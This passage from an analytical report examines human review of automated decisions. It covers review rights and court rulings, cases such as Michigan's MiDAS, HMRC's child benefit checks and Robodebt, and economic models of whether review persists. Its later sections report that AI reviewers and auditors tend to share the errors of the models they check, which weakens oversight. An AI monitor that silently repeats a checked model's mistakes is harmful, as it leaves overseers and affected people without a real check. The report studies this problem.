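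Clearly telling rejected applicants about their right could increase the number of reviews. If it doubled *r* from 2% to 4%, the lender would need to review another 2,000 cases, which is work for less than one extra employee.

A right to human review on request also gives a company little reason to refuse fewer people. If the online shop were covered by such a law, each review cost $20 and 2% of refused customers asked for one, the expected cost of a refusal would rise by 40 cents and the shop's single cutoff would move from 0.167 to 0.168. A duty to involve a person in every refusal would affect the shop much more. In the first example, with 10,000 orders, staff would also have to handle the 200 automatic refusals, which would raise the review rate from 5% to 7%.

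### When human involvement is meaningful

All three designs depend on what counts as human involvement. The EU authorities' 2018 guidelines require more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

California's privacy regulator includes a similar test in its rules on automated decisions, which companies must follow from January 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. An employee who sees only a score, or who needs a manager's permission to depart from the score, fails this test.

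Neither test sets a minimum time, but a reviewer with authority and a full file still needs enough time to read it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process helped pay doctors faster. A regulator could easily use the software's logs to compare the time reviewers spend with the length of the files.

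In the best-known court case on meaningful human involvement, Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, and the company said that two members of its risk team had to agree before it closed an account. In March 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted on that basis that people had made the decisions. The appeal court disagreed in April 2023, finding that Uber hadn't shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic or explained what qualifications or knowledge they had.

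The appeal ruling put the burden of proof on Uber, which holds the records. Two signatures were not enough without evidence of what the signers had done. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it still hadn't given two of the drivers the information they were entitled to under the ruling.

In December 2023, Austria's highest administrative court followed the SCHUFA ruling in a case about software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. The employment service argued that its advisers had the final say. The court sent the case back for closer examination of whether the software's estimate in fact determined what the advisers did.

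These tests cover the conditions of a review but not its results. People often follow wrong recommendations, and a reviewer with the authority, the time and the whole file could still follow every one. The planted cases described earlier would reveal this, but none of these tests requires a company to use them.

### Whether the rights keep people in the process

One argument for these laws is that they apply whether or not the software is uncertain. A better model leaves fewer cases in the review band, but a lender with an excellent model still refuses people, and some of them will ask why. To answer them, the lender has to keep staff who understand the decisions and can reverse them. The number of requests grows in proportion to the number of applications. The laws also cover more decisions than they did a few years ago, including consumer loans in Europe and dismissals in California.

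Critics reply that companies will meet the requirement with token approval, since the cheapest way to comply is to have somebody click "confirm" all day. Green argues that such oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. The Uber ruling shows that courts can recognise token review, though the drivers had to go to an appeal court to prove it. A right to review on request is less prone to token approval than a duty to review every case, because a reviewer with 2,000 disputed files, each with a letter from the applicant, has more information about each case than one with 100,000 files and no objections.

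Another objection is that the rights mostly lead to review of refusals, and only a small share of those. Suppose 5% of the lender's 100,000 refusals are mistakes, and wrongly refused applicants are five times as likely as the others to request review. About 417 of the 2,000 requests would then come from the 5,000 wrongly refused applicants. Even if reviewers made no mistakes, more than 4,500 wrong refusals would stand. As in any appeal system, reviewers would never see wrong approvals.

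Under the Digital Services Act, people who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, which partly answers this objection. For loans, the best reply is that the right exists to protect applicants rather than to measure errors. It gives someone with an unusual case a chance to explain it, even if most people never use that chance. A regulator that also wants lenders to find wrong approvals should require random audits.

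A human reviewer may decide less accurately than the software. About 90% of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm. But a review that can only overturn a refusal can't leave the applicant worse off at that stage, except by wasting their time or giving them a loan they can't repay. The lender bears much of the cost of a mistaken reversal, and with 2,000 reviews a year that cost is limited. The case for requiring a human check on every decision is much weaker where reviewers are less accurate than the software, because it would expose all 1,000,000 decisions to their errors.

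Britain lowered the legal minimum in February 2026, and the recital in the EU's June draft would lower it for contracts. The British act also lets a minister specify, by regulation, kinds of cases that do or don't have meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to decide whether a quick click on "confirm" counts.

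## When organisations widened human review after failures

Some organisations have brought people back into decisions they had automated, usually after mistakes were reported in newspapers or raised in a parliament. Most of the well-documented cases involve government benefits, where auditors and public inquiries publish what went wrong.

A reversal means that people went back to making decisions that software had been making alone, or to checking them before they took effect. Apologies, compensation, corrected formulas and the withdrawal of a whole scheme don't count. A promise to hire reviewers counts only once they have started work. By this definition, several famous failures of automation didn't lead to a reversal.

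### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS decided whether many people claiming unemployment benefit in Michigan had committed fraud, and set their penalties. Staff later re-examined the cases that nobody had appealed. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), they reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone, and 44% of another 22,589 in cases that it had opened and then referred to an investigator.

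The difference suggests that the investigators prevented many errors, although the software may have referred a different kind of case. But a process that wrongly accuses 44% of people isn't safe, even with an investigator involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains what went wrong in the cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals up to that point, the agency had averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter.

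Suppose a woman earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefit for the other nine. Averaging gives her $400 in each of the 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden earnings in every week she claimed. An investigator who sees only the quarterly total will probably make the same mistake as the software. He needs weekly figures from her employer to catch it, and the agency reported that employers were often slow to cooperate.

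The 85% measures wrong accusations of fraud, not wrong decisions about money. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat.

In August 2015, Michigan stopped making fraud findings automatically and allowed only trained staff to make them. The agency's statements don't explain the timing, and most of the public pressure came afterwards. A state auditor reported in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals had upheld the finding of fraud, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). In December 2016, a partial re-examination found that 93% of the findings it covered were wrong, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress, demanded that the state check the rest (Michigan Public's *State review* (2016)).

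The agency reassigned its director in January 2017, the Associated Press (2017) reported, and settled a federal lawsuit soon afterwards. The settlement made binding some practices that had been in place since August 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). So the lawsuit and pressure from politicians probably contributed more to the full re-examination, which led to refunds of more than $20.8 million, than to the return of human decisions.

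### YouTube with fewer moderators

In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its moderators home because of the pandemic and let software remove more videos before a person had reviewed them. Removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter (2020).

YouTube expected the software to make more mistakes than people did, so it took two precautions, described in its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*. It put extra resources into handling appeals, and it didn't issue strikes (formal penalties against a channel) for videos removed without human review unless the software's confidence was very high.

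The number of appeals doubled from one quarter to the next, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. Search Engine Journal reported that YouTube reinstated about 160,000 videos. Successful appeals therefore roughly quadrupled while removals didn't quite double, so the share of removals that YouTube reversed rose from about 0.7% to 1.4%. The true error rate could be far higher, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals.

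Neal Mohan, then the chief product officer, pointed out that more than half of the removed videos had no views, and over 80% had fewer than ten (Input). The low view counts are good evidence that the software acted quickly, but they don't show whether the videos broke the rules.

By September YouTube was bringing more reviewers back. This reversal was easy because the company had automated the work in an emergency and still employed people who knew how to do it. An organisation that has dismissed its reviewers would have to recruit and train new ones first.

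### The payroll check in British child benefit

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but many don't tell HMRC. In 2024 HMRC ran a pilot that compared the records of 200,000 claimants with airline passenger data held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The pilot picked out claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

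The travel data show who intended to fly, so a family that cancelled a trip could appear to have emigrated. Experienced staff therefore first checked payroll records for signs that the claimant still had a job in Britain. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that this check removed 12% of the matches. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 of the remaining claimants and found that 61% were ineligible.

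When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it dropped the upfront check. The experienced staff weren't available in time, and managers considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. A workshop of operational staff, analysts and policy officials had agreed the change in May, without a formal assessment of the risks. The search also covered five years of travel instead of one. HMRC hadn't planned this and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. For trips to most European countries, claimants got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

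By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. One was a mother who had taken her son to New York for five days, according to the BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*. HMRC confirmed 59% of the claims as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect, and the rest were still open in April 2026. In a press release, the National Audit Office put the number of eligible claimants at "over 8000" instead of about 14,000, probably because it left out those cleared by a later payroll check.

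Both percentages depend on how HMRC settled the cases. It let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some of the 59% may have been ineligible. Its procedure was to end payments to people who didn't reply, though some of them may have been entitled to the money.

HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October and trained the temporary staff to do a simpler version of the payroll check. By mid-November this had restored 5,327 payments. If the staff could learn this check in a few weeks, HMRC could presumably have taught it to them in August.

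When the scheme restarted in March 2026, the payroll check came at the beginning and claimants had a month to reply before any suspension. HMRC opened 50 enquiries a week at first, compared with 5,240 in the busiest week of the autumn, and checked the quality of every one.

HMRC says it never used automated decision-making, because a member of staff made each decision to suspend a payment. By that account, there was no automated decision-making to reverse. But staff who had only a travel record couldn't tell a cancelled holiday from a move abroad. Their involvement therefore added little, and the restored check matters more than whether a person made each decision.

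### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to Information Age, the software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, it raised a debt automatically. The scheme sent debt notices to 526,000 people.

This was Michigan's averaging error on a larger scale, and it was worse for people with irregular work because the average covered a whole year. The public inquiry's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, found that the method was inaccurate as well as unlawful. It also called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. The software could not depart from its fixed rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

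The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaging. This timeline comes from *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary held by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The Conversation reported a plan to keep averaging as one part of the assessment, add "proof points" and give compliance staff a role.

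Although that plan resembled a reversal, Robodebt is better classified as a withdrawal because the scheme ended. Having a person approve each debt would not have made the averaging lawful. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* lists the commission's recommendations on automation as a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how the process works and publication of the rules. These resemble a right to review on request more than a duty to have a person make every decision.

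### Two kinds of benefit cancellation

Australian job seekers can lose their benefits if they repeatedly miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, an official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse for the latest failure. If the official recorded no reasonable excuse, the computer cancelled the payment.

In April 2022 parliament changed "must" to "may" in the law on these cancellations. From then on, somebody had to consider whether cancellation was the right response even if there was no excuse, but nobody changed the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the employment department's policy team had assumed its lawyers knew how the process worked, while the lawyers had assumed the policy team understood the amendment.

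The system cancelled payments 985 times, affecting 964 people, before the department paused these decisions in July 2024 (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*). An employee had looked at every case, but only to judge the recipient's excuse for the failure. If the automation rate had counted only cases with no employee involved, it would have been zero, even though the software alone decided to cancel the payments, a decision the law now required a person to consider.

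The government has since announced A$44 million to fix the framework, mostly to pay for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's secretary, Duggan, expected these cancellations to resume in the first quarter of 2027. They remain paused until then, which protects claimants better than review would but also means the penalty can't be applied.

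After one failure in the same framework, human review doesn't seem to have increased at all. If the system suspends someone's payment, the person has four weeks to get back in touch or give a valid reason, and may otherwise lose the benefit. From December 2020 the software miscalculated the four weeks, and the notices didn't work as intended. The department discovered this in September 2024 while making other changes to the system, and stopped the cancellations. According to the Guardian, more than 300,000 people lost payments illegally.

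These cancellations resumed on 26 October 2026. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* lists corrected dates and clearer notices among the changes, but no new human decision before a payment stops. This may be sensible, because a reviewer would probably have accepted a wrong date shown on a screen, whereas corrected software should get it right every time. But without that review, a payment could stop because a claimant missed the deadline through an illness the system has no record of.

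On the same day the department resumed another penalty, suspension for refusing suitable work. Before such a suspension begins, the private firms that run employment services must now declare that they are satisfied a refusal took place (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations). Deciding whether a job offer was suitable takes more judgment than counting four weeks, so the extra human step makes sense, provided staff don't sign the declaration without checking the case.

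### What forced each change

| Case | What re-examination or appeals found | Time from start to change | Main pressure | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fraud findings | 85% of software-only findings reversed | 22 months | Unclear for the change itself | Yes |
| YouTube removals | 50% of appeals succeeded | 6 months | Rising errors and the end of an emergency | Yes |
| British child benefit | 59% of claimants eligible | 3 months | Phone calls, press and MPs | No, on HMRC's account |
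| Robodebt | Method unlawful | About 4 years | Campaigners, press, politicians and legal aid | No, withdrawn |
| Australian cancellations for repeated failures | All unlawful | 27 months | The department's doubts about legality | Not yet |
| Australian cancellations after four weeks | Wrong dates and faulty notices | 45 months | Chance discovery by staff | No |

Only two of the six cases clearly qualify. The list includes only cases that became public, so two in six is not a reliable estimate of how often failures lead to reversals. A private company can widen its review band after a bad month, or decide not to, without telling anyone.

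Press coverage and MPs' questions worked fastest, at least in Britain. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* describes how reporting by The Detail and the Guardian led politicians from several parties to demand answers. HMRC also had its own warning sign, as weekly calls from affected claimants rose from 4% of open enquiries in mid-September to 13% two weeks later. Total complaints about Child Benefit didn't rise, so a manager watching only that figure would have seen nothing wrong.

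HMRC took time to stop opening enquiries. In the two weeks from 13 October, as the problem was becoming obvious, it opened nearly 10,000 more, about 40% of the total.

Legal challenges were slower. Australian tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous Robodebt cases, yet the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A ruling on one person's debt leaves the department free to send the same notice to other people. A settlement covering the whole procedure, like Michigan's, is more useful because it makes it harder to return to automatic findings.

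Auditors and ombudsmen mostly became involved after the decisions had stopped. They didn't detect the failures, but they explained them well and pushed for better remedies. Financial loss to the organisation doesn't seem to have forced the change in any of the six cases. Payment fraud is very different, because a shop that approves too many bad orders soon notices the disputes.

### Errors that could have come to light earlier

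HMRC had a good opportunity to catch its mistake before it expanded the enquiries in mid-September. It had opened about 2,000 by then, and nearly 1,000 of those claimants had already had their month to reply. Settling a random 100 of these cases first would probably have been enough to distinguish a 59% share of eligible claimants from the 39% that the pilot's results implied. This would have taken little work compared with handling more than 22,500 phone calls later.

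Michigan's appeals were an even stronger warning. Fraud was not upheld in 92% of them. Appeals usually exaggerate the error rate, but this figure was close to the 85% of software-only findings that staff later reversed among people who hadn't appealed. Only about 7% of the cases were settled on appeal, however, and the state auditor found that the agency had failed to notify people properly, so many people couldn't appeal in time. A small number of appeals can therefore mean that people don't know about the decision, not that they accept it.

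In Australia, the ombudsman found that both agencies' quality checks missed the unlawful cancellations. Checking each decision against the official procedure can't reveal that the procedure itself is unlawful, so somebody also has to check the procedure against the law, especially after the law changes.

### Who paid for the mistakes

Many of the people who lost money were among those least able to challenge the decision. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), First Nations people were 46% of those affected by the 985 cancellations, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. By December 2025 the department had repaid 604 people an average of about A$1,445, but the ombudsman judged the process unfair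 because it made others find old records to prove their losses.

HMRC estimates that its first rollout saved £60 million. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation. It also had to handle the calls and fix the process, but most of the harm from a wrong suspension fell on the family that lost the payment.

This changes where an organisation will set its threshold if it counts only its own costs. If the example shop bore only $4 of the $40 cost of refusing a good customer, its single cutoff would fall from 0.167 to 0.02, and it would refuse customers who were 98% likely to be honest. Compensation that covered the full loss would raise the cutoff again without any rule about human review.

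### Whether the reviewers stayed

In Michigan, people still handled accusations of fraud several years later. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that the agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals between January 2020 and December 2022 and closed 99.9% of them after manual review. The agency also opened 2.1 million fraud investigations in that period and closed most of them, partly by applying rules built into its MiDAS software.

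Even with human review, Michigan overpaid more than $6 billion after March 2020 on claims that it should have flagged as possible fraud, according to Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023). The surge in pandemic claims is a more likely cause than the 2015 change, but requiring staff to make every finding of fraud doesn't catch claims that nobody questions. About 800,000 investigations were open in December 2022, and the agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent, but honest claimants were also waiting.

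YouTube's help pages still say that, in most cases, software flags content to a trained reviewer before the company acts (YouTube). The company's own figures conflict on how much it automates, so it's hard to know how much of the 2020 change has lasted.

HMRC's restored payroll check is too recent to judge. In late April 2026, HMRC doubled the number of new enquiries to 100 a week, still only about 5,200 a year, and it plans to increase the number further. It expects long-term savings to stay close to the original estimate of £366 million over five years, which would probably require many more cases. HMRC dropped the check in 2025 because it lacked experienced staff, and it will be tempted to do so again if the number of cases grows faster than the team.

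## Whether review settles at a stable level or falls to zero

If HMRC's caseload grows faster than its experienced staff, people will check a smaller share of it. The argument that this will happen everywhere, until nobody reviews anything, has four premises:

- Models keep improving, so fewer cases fall in the review band.
- Human time becomes more expensive relative to computing.
- Companies that review less have lower costs and undercut the rest.
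- AI takes over whatever cases are left.

All four are at least partly true. But a review rate can fall for decades without reaching zero, so evidence of a decline doesn't show that review will end.

### Better models and new doubtful cases

Suppose the example shop reviews 5% of its orders, and every year a better model halves the share that is doubtful. If nothing else changes, the review rate drops below 0.2% within five years. If new kinds of fraud, new customers and new products also add doubtful orders equal to 1% of the total each year, the rate falls to 3.5% after one year and 2.75% after two, and levels off at 2%. In general, if the model leaves a share *k* of the old doubtful cases each year and new ones add *a*, the rate settles at *a*/(1 − *k*), which is zero only if *a* is zero.

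Thieves are the obvious source of new cases, because the more orders software approves without review, the more they gain from a method that earns low scores. But if the method works, their orders score below the band, so the review rate rises only after the shop discovers the fraud and adjusts its software. A shop that had stopped auditing could see its review rate fall for months while its fraud losses rose. Adaptive thieves are therefore a better reason to keep random audits than to keep referrals.

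The mix of cases also changes without anyone trying to game the system. The pandemic, for example, more than doubled the overpayment rate in US unemployment insurance. After changes like this, the need for human review returns in bursts, which an organisation can manage only if it still has people who know the work.

Expansion into harder business can raise the review rate even while the software improves. Suppose the shop reviews 2% of its 10,000 domestic orders. If it adds 2,000 foreign orders and reviews 20% of them, its overall rate rises to 5%. Automation makes such expansion more likely because it frees staff for difficult orders. But software may later learn to handle those too. UnitedHealth says this has happened with very complex claims. New doubtful cases can keep the rate above zero for a long time, but they may not arrive at a constant pace.

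### Holding back a better model

Companies may also choose not to use the best AI they could have. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) explains why, using a model of a company with one employee and one AI.

The company must pick a project without knowing what any of them is worth. The AI identifies the best one with probability *E*. The employee can also investigate, and succeeds with a probability equal to her effort *e*, but she dislikes effort and somewhat prefers a different project. If the AI has the final say, her work matters only when the AI fails, so a better AI gives her less reason to try, and she may "fall asleep at the wheel".

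In a simple version of the model, she chooses *e* = 1 − *E*. Let *α* be the value to the company of her favourite project, as a share of the best project's value. On the same scale, the company's expected payoff is

*E* + *α*(1 − *E*)².

With *α* = 0.8, the results are:

| Chance that the AI finds the best project | Employee's effort | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
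| 37.5% | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

This company is worse off with a mediocre AI than with none. It should adopt the AI only once it is right more than 75% of the time, and the employee's effort then drops from 1 to about a quarter. Human involvement would therefore stay the same for a long time and then fall suddenly. Athey and colleagues also find that when the employee has the final say, a company may prefer an AI biased towards projects she dislikes, because she'll work harder to avoid its choice.

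The model probably overstates the case for holding back the AI, because in it the company can't save a salary by replacing the employee. The company could also keep her attentive by planting test cases instead of making the AI worse. The effect disappears when the AI is perfect, so it can delay the end of review but not prevent it.

### Specialists for the exceptions

Economists have a standard explanation of why exceptions go to experts. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) assumes that matching a problem with somebody who knows how to solve it is costly. Under that assumption, the efficient organisation is a hierarchy in which production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and specialists handle the rest.

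Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to such a hierarchy. Each person has knowledge *z* between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems that person can solve. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable "solver", who spends a fraction *h* of a working period on the question whether or not the solver knows the answer. One solver can therefore support

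*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

workers. All AI agents have the same knowledge, *z*<sub>AI</sub>, which is below 1, and computing is so plentiful that human time is the scarce resource.

Suppose an expert needs a tenth of a period to answer a question. If AI solves 90% of problems, she can support 100 AI agents, and if it solves 99%, she can support 1,000. Exceptions fall from 10% of problems to 1%, but with 1,000 agents to support she is as busy as before.

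In the model, the pay of an expert who supports AI agents depends on the share of their exceptions she can solve. She earns (*z* − *z*<sub>AI</sub>) / (*h*(1 − *z*<sub>AI</sub>)) solved problems per period, where *z* and *z*<sub>AI</sub> are the shares of all problems that she and the AI can solve. With *h* = 0.1, someone who can solve everything earns 10, however good the AI becomes, as long as it isn't perfect. Someone who can solve 95% of problems earns 5 when AI solves 90%, and has nothing to add once AI also solves 95%. Better AI would therefore make most reviewers redundant well before exceptions stopped needing review.

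The effect on the number of human solvers depends on how capable the AI is. An AI as capable as today's workers moves people from routine work into problem-solving, while one as capable as today's solvers moves some solvers into routine work.

Ide and Talamàs also find that some AI agents always work alone, because there are too many of them for people to support. If computing keeps growing, the share of problems that reach a person falls towards zero, while the experts' hours stay the same. In a variant where there is more computing than work, everybody who can solve fewer problems than the AI becomes unemployed, but the most knowledgeable people still handle the ones it can't solve.

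These experts survive in the model because it assumes that AI doesn't know everything, so the model can't be evidence that review will last. It also assumes that an AI agent can detect when it can't solve a problem, and that the only loss from an unsolved problem is the missing output. But a payment model can approve a fraudulent payment with complete confidence and lose $200.

*The Turing Valley* (2024) drops the assumption that one can rank people and AI on a single scale. If each has knowledge the other lacks, passing a case to a person can be worthwhile even when the AI is better at most things, and together they may solve problems that neither could solve alone. American Express's authorizers had this kind of advantage when they could ask a cardholder what had happened.

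### The price of human time

The shop's thresholds depend on the cost of a review relative to the losses it prevents, not on its cost relative to the price of computing. A review now costs $4. With the fallible reviewers described earlier, even the most useful review would stop being worthwhile at $25. If the cost of reviewers rose 3% a year faster than the cost of errors, review would reach that point in 62 years, or in 19 years if the difference were 10%.

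Cheap computing can also lower the cost of human review. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says AI agents have halved the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). If a similar tool cut the shop's cost per review from $4 to $2, its review band would widen from 0.037–0.436 to 0.025–0.462, and people would review more orders.

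Human checking may become more expensive in the long run. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models its cost as the wage multiplied by the time until the true outcome appears, divided by the checkers' accumulated experience. When AI takes over junior work, fewer people gain that experience, so the cost of checking rises while the amount to check grows. Practice on simulated cases could replace some of the lost training. The argument is theoretical, but it fits fraud review, where new analysts presumably learn on the simple cases that software is now taking over.

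### Who pays for the errors

Whether competition drives out review depends mainly on who pays for mistakes. On a normal day, the shop's five analysts cost $1,000 and save it about $4,050 in losses. A rival with the same orders but no analysts would have costs about 31 cents higher per order, so competition would favour the shop that reviews.

If the shop bore only 10% of the cost of its errors, and its customers or the public bore the rest, even the most useful review would not be worth its $4 cost. That review would save $25 for a shop that bears all its losses, but only $2.50 for this one. Abolishing review would save the shop $595 a day and let it charge 6 cents less per order than a rival that kept its analysts. With these figures, no review pays for itself once the shop's share of the losses is below 16%.

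Catalini and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a general model, in which a company spends more on checking when it faces more liability or deploys more AI agents, and spends the minimum when it faces no liability. They expect companies to keep hiring expert checkers where failure has serious consequences, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Elsewhere they expect too little checking, partly because companies can use the tools and precedents that other companies' checks produce.

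The fraud and mortgage cases fit this prediction, since merchants pay for disputed orders and lenders have to buy back faulty loans. The failures in government benefits fit it too, since claimants bore most of the harm and the errors often went on for years. But liability works poorly when losses arrive late. A life insurer that loosens its checks can undercut its competitors for years before extra death claims reveal the mistake, by which time they may have loosened theirs too. A legal duty to involve a person avoids this problem because it applies to every competitor at once.

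### AI reviewers for referred cases

AI systems already investigate many of the cases that used to go straight to people. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent a bank has deployed to question customers, work out whether each case is a fraud, a scam or a dispute, and hand it on. There were no labelled chat logs to test it on, so the evaluation relied partly on simulated customers.

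The performance of such systems depends heavily on the evidence they can get. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested ways of ranking money-laundering alerts on a scale where 1 is perfect. A language model that saw only the alert scored 0.52, less than ordinary machine learning. A model that used the links between accounts scored 0.69. A full system, in which a language model retrieved evidence and had its explanations checked, scored 0.75.

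Insurance claims are harder to automate when the facts change. *InsClaimBench* (2026) contains 3,780 car, property and health claims, many of them variants of the same claim with one or more facts altered. When a new fact should have changed part of the decision, language models that had judged the original claim correctly failed to update that part 29% to 40% of the time. This is a serious weakness for pended claims, which are often on hold because a fact is missing. Models also sometimes reached the right payment through wrong reasoning, which an audit of payments alone wouldn't catch.

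Even an accurate AI reviewer may add little if it makes the same mistakes as the model that referred the case. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) calls it unclear whether an AI investigator improves on the underlying fraud classifier. The best evidence so far comes from a different task. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two fast classifiers with language models on 5,003 judgments of essays, chatbot replies and similar texts that people had also rated. They then simulated a review band in which a classifier kept the judgments it was confident about and passed the rest to a language model.

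Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. When the classifier Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" may reflect the human raters' conventions, and fraud has clearer right answers than essay quality. But the errors overlapped even though the models come from different companies and work differently, so a shop can't assume that a reviewer from another vendor will give an independent second opinion.

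This problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

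Shared errors are most harmful in random audits. Suppose an AI auditor repeats 96% of the approving model's mistakes. With a perfect auditor, 2,995 clean audits rule out an error rate above 0.1%, but with this one they rule out only a rate above 2.5%.

People also repeat a model's mistakes when they follow its recommendation, so an AI reviewer only needs to catch more errors than they do. Planted cases could measure how many errors each catches. The AI is much cheaper. The most expensive language model in Rao and Callison-Burch's main test cost about 0.4 cents per judgment, roughly a thousandth of the shop's $4 human review.

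The most promising remedy is to have the reviewer gather new information. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that, for cybersecurity alerts, models reviewing a conclusion within the same chain of reasoning did more harm than good. The proposed system instead uses separate agents that challenge the conclusion and can request more evidence. For example, an AI reviewer that phones the customer might catch a fraud that it would miss if it only reread the order.

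Of the four premises, this one supports zero referrals most strongly. The next models could overcome the weaknesses found in these tests, and if an AI can make the same phone call, there is no obvious reason why a person must decide a doubtful order. The case for removing people from audits is weaker, because someone has to check whether the approving model and its AI reviewer are wrong about the same cases.

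### Fewer reviews per case, or fewer reviewers

Testing an error rate takes about the same number of audits at any volume, so the 2,995 audits are 3% of 100,000 approvals but 0.03% of 10 million. At either volume, an analyst who reads 50 orders a day needs about 60 working days to finish them. If audits were the only human work left, the share of cases that people examine could fall a hundredfold without anyone losing a job.

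This changes if a company wants to limit the number of errors instead of their share. Suppose it will accept at most 100 wrong approvals a year. With 100,000 approvals, the limit is 0.1%, and 2,995 clean audits are enough, or about 3% of approvals. With 10 million approvals, the limit is 0.001%, and the company needs about 300,000 clean audits, which is still 3%. A bank that must avoid almost every payment to a terrorist group is closer to this case than a shop that treats fraud as a percentage of sales.

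The number of reviewers can also stay the same while the share of cases referred to them falls. If the shop grows from 10,000 orders a day to 100,000 and its review rate drops from 2.5% to 0.25%, five analysts still review 250 orders a day. If AI has taken over the simple cases and the 250 that remain take twice as long to review, the shop needs ten analysts. If volume is flat, a lower review rate reduces the work unless each case takes longer.

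### Three possible end states

Human review could end up in one of three conditions. Audits count as reviews here, although they happen after the decision.

- **A steady rate.** People examine a fixed share of cases, so the number of reviews grows with volume. New doubtful cases would have to keep arriving as fast as software learned to handle the old ones. A right to review on request could also produce a steady rate, though perhaps only 0.2% of decisions.
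- **A vanishing rate with constant staff.** People examine roughly the same number of cases each year while the total keeps growing. Ide and Talamàs's model leads here if computing keeps expanding, and so do audits that test a fixed error rate.
- **No review at all.** No person examines any case, before or after the decision. AI would have to investigate the doubtful cases and also detect its own errors.

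The table shows what each would look like at a shop that now has 10,000 orders a day and 250 human reviews.

| Orders a day | Reviews at a steady rate | Reviews with constant staff | Reviews on the way to none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 250 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 25,000 | 250 | 0 |

A falling review rate can mean either that a constant staff is reviewing a smaller share of a growing caseload or that review is disappearing. Telling these apart requires counting the cases people examine over a period in which volume grows several times over. The hours they spend matter too, since 250 quick confirmations are much less work than 250 investigations.

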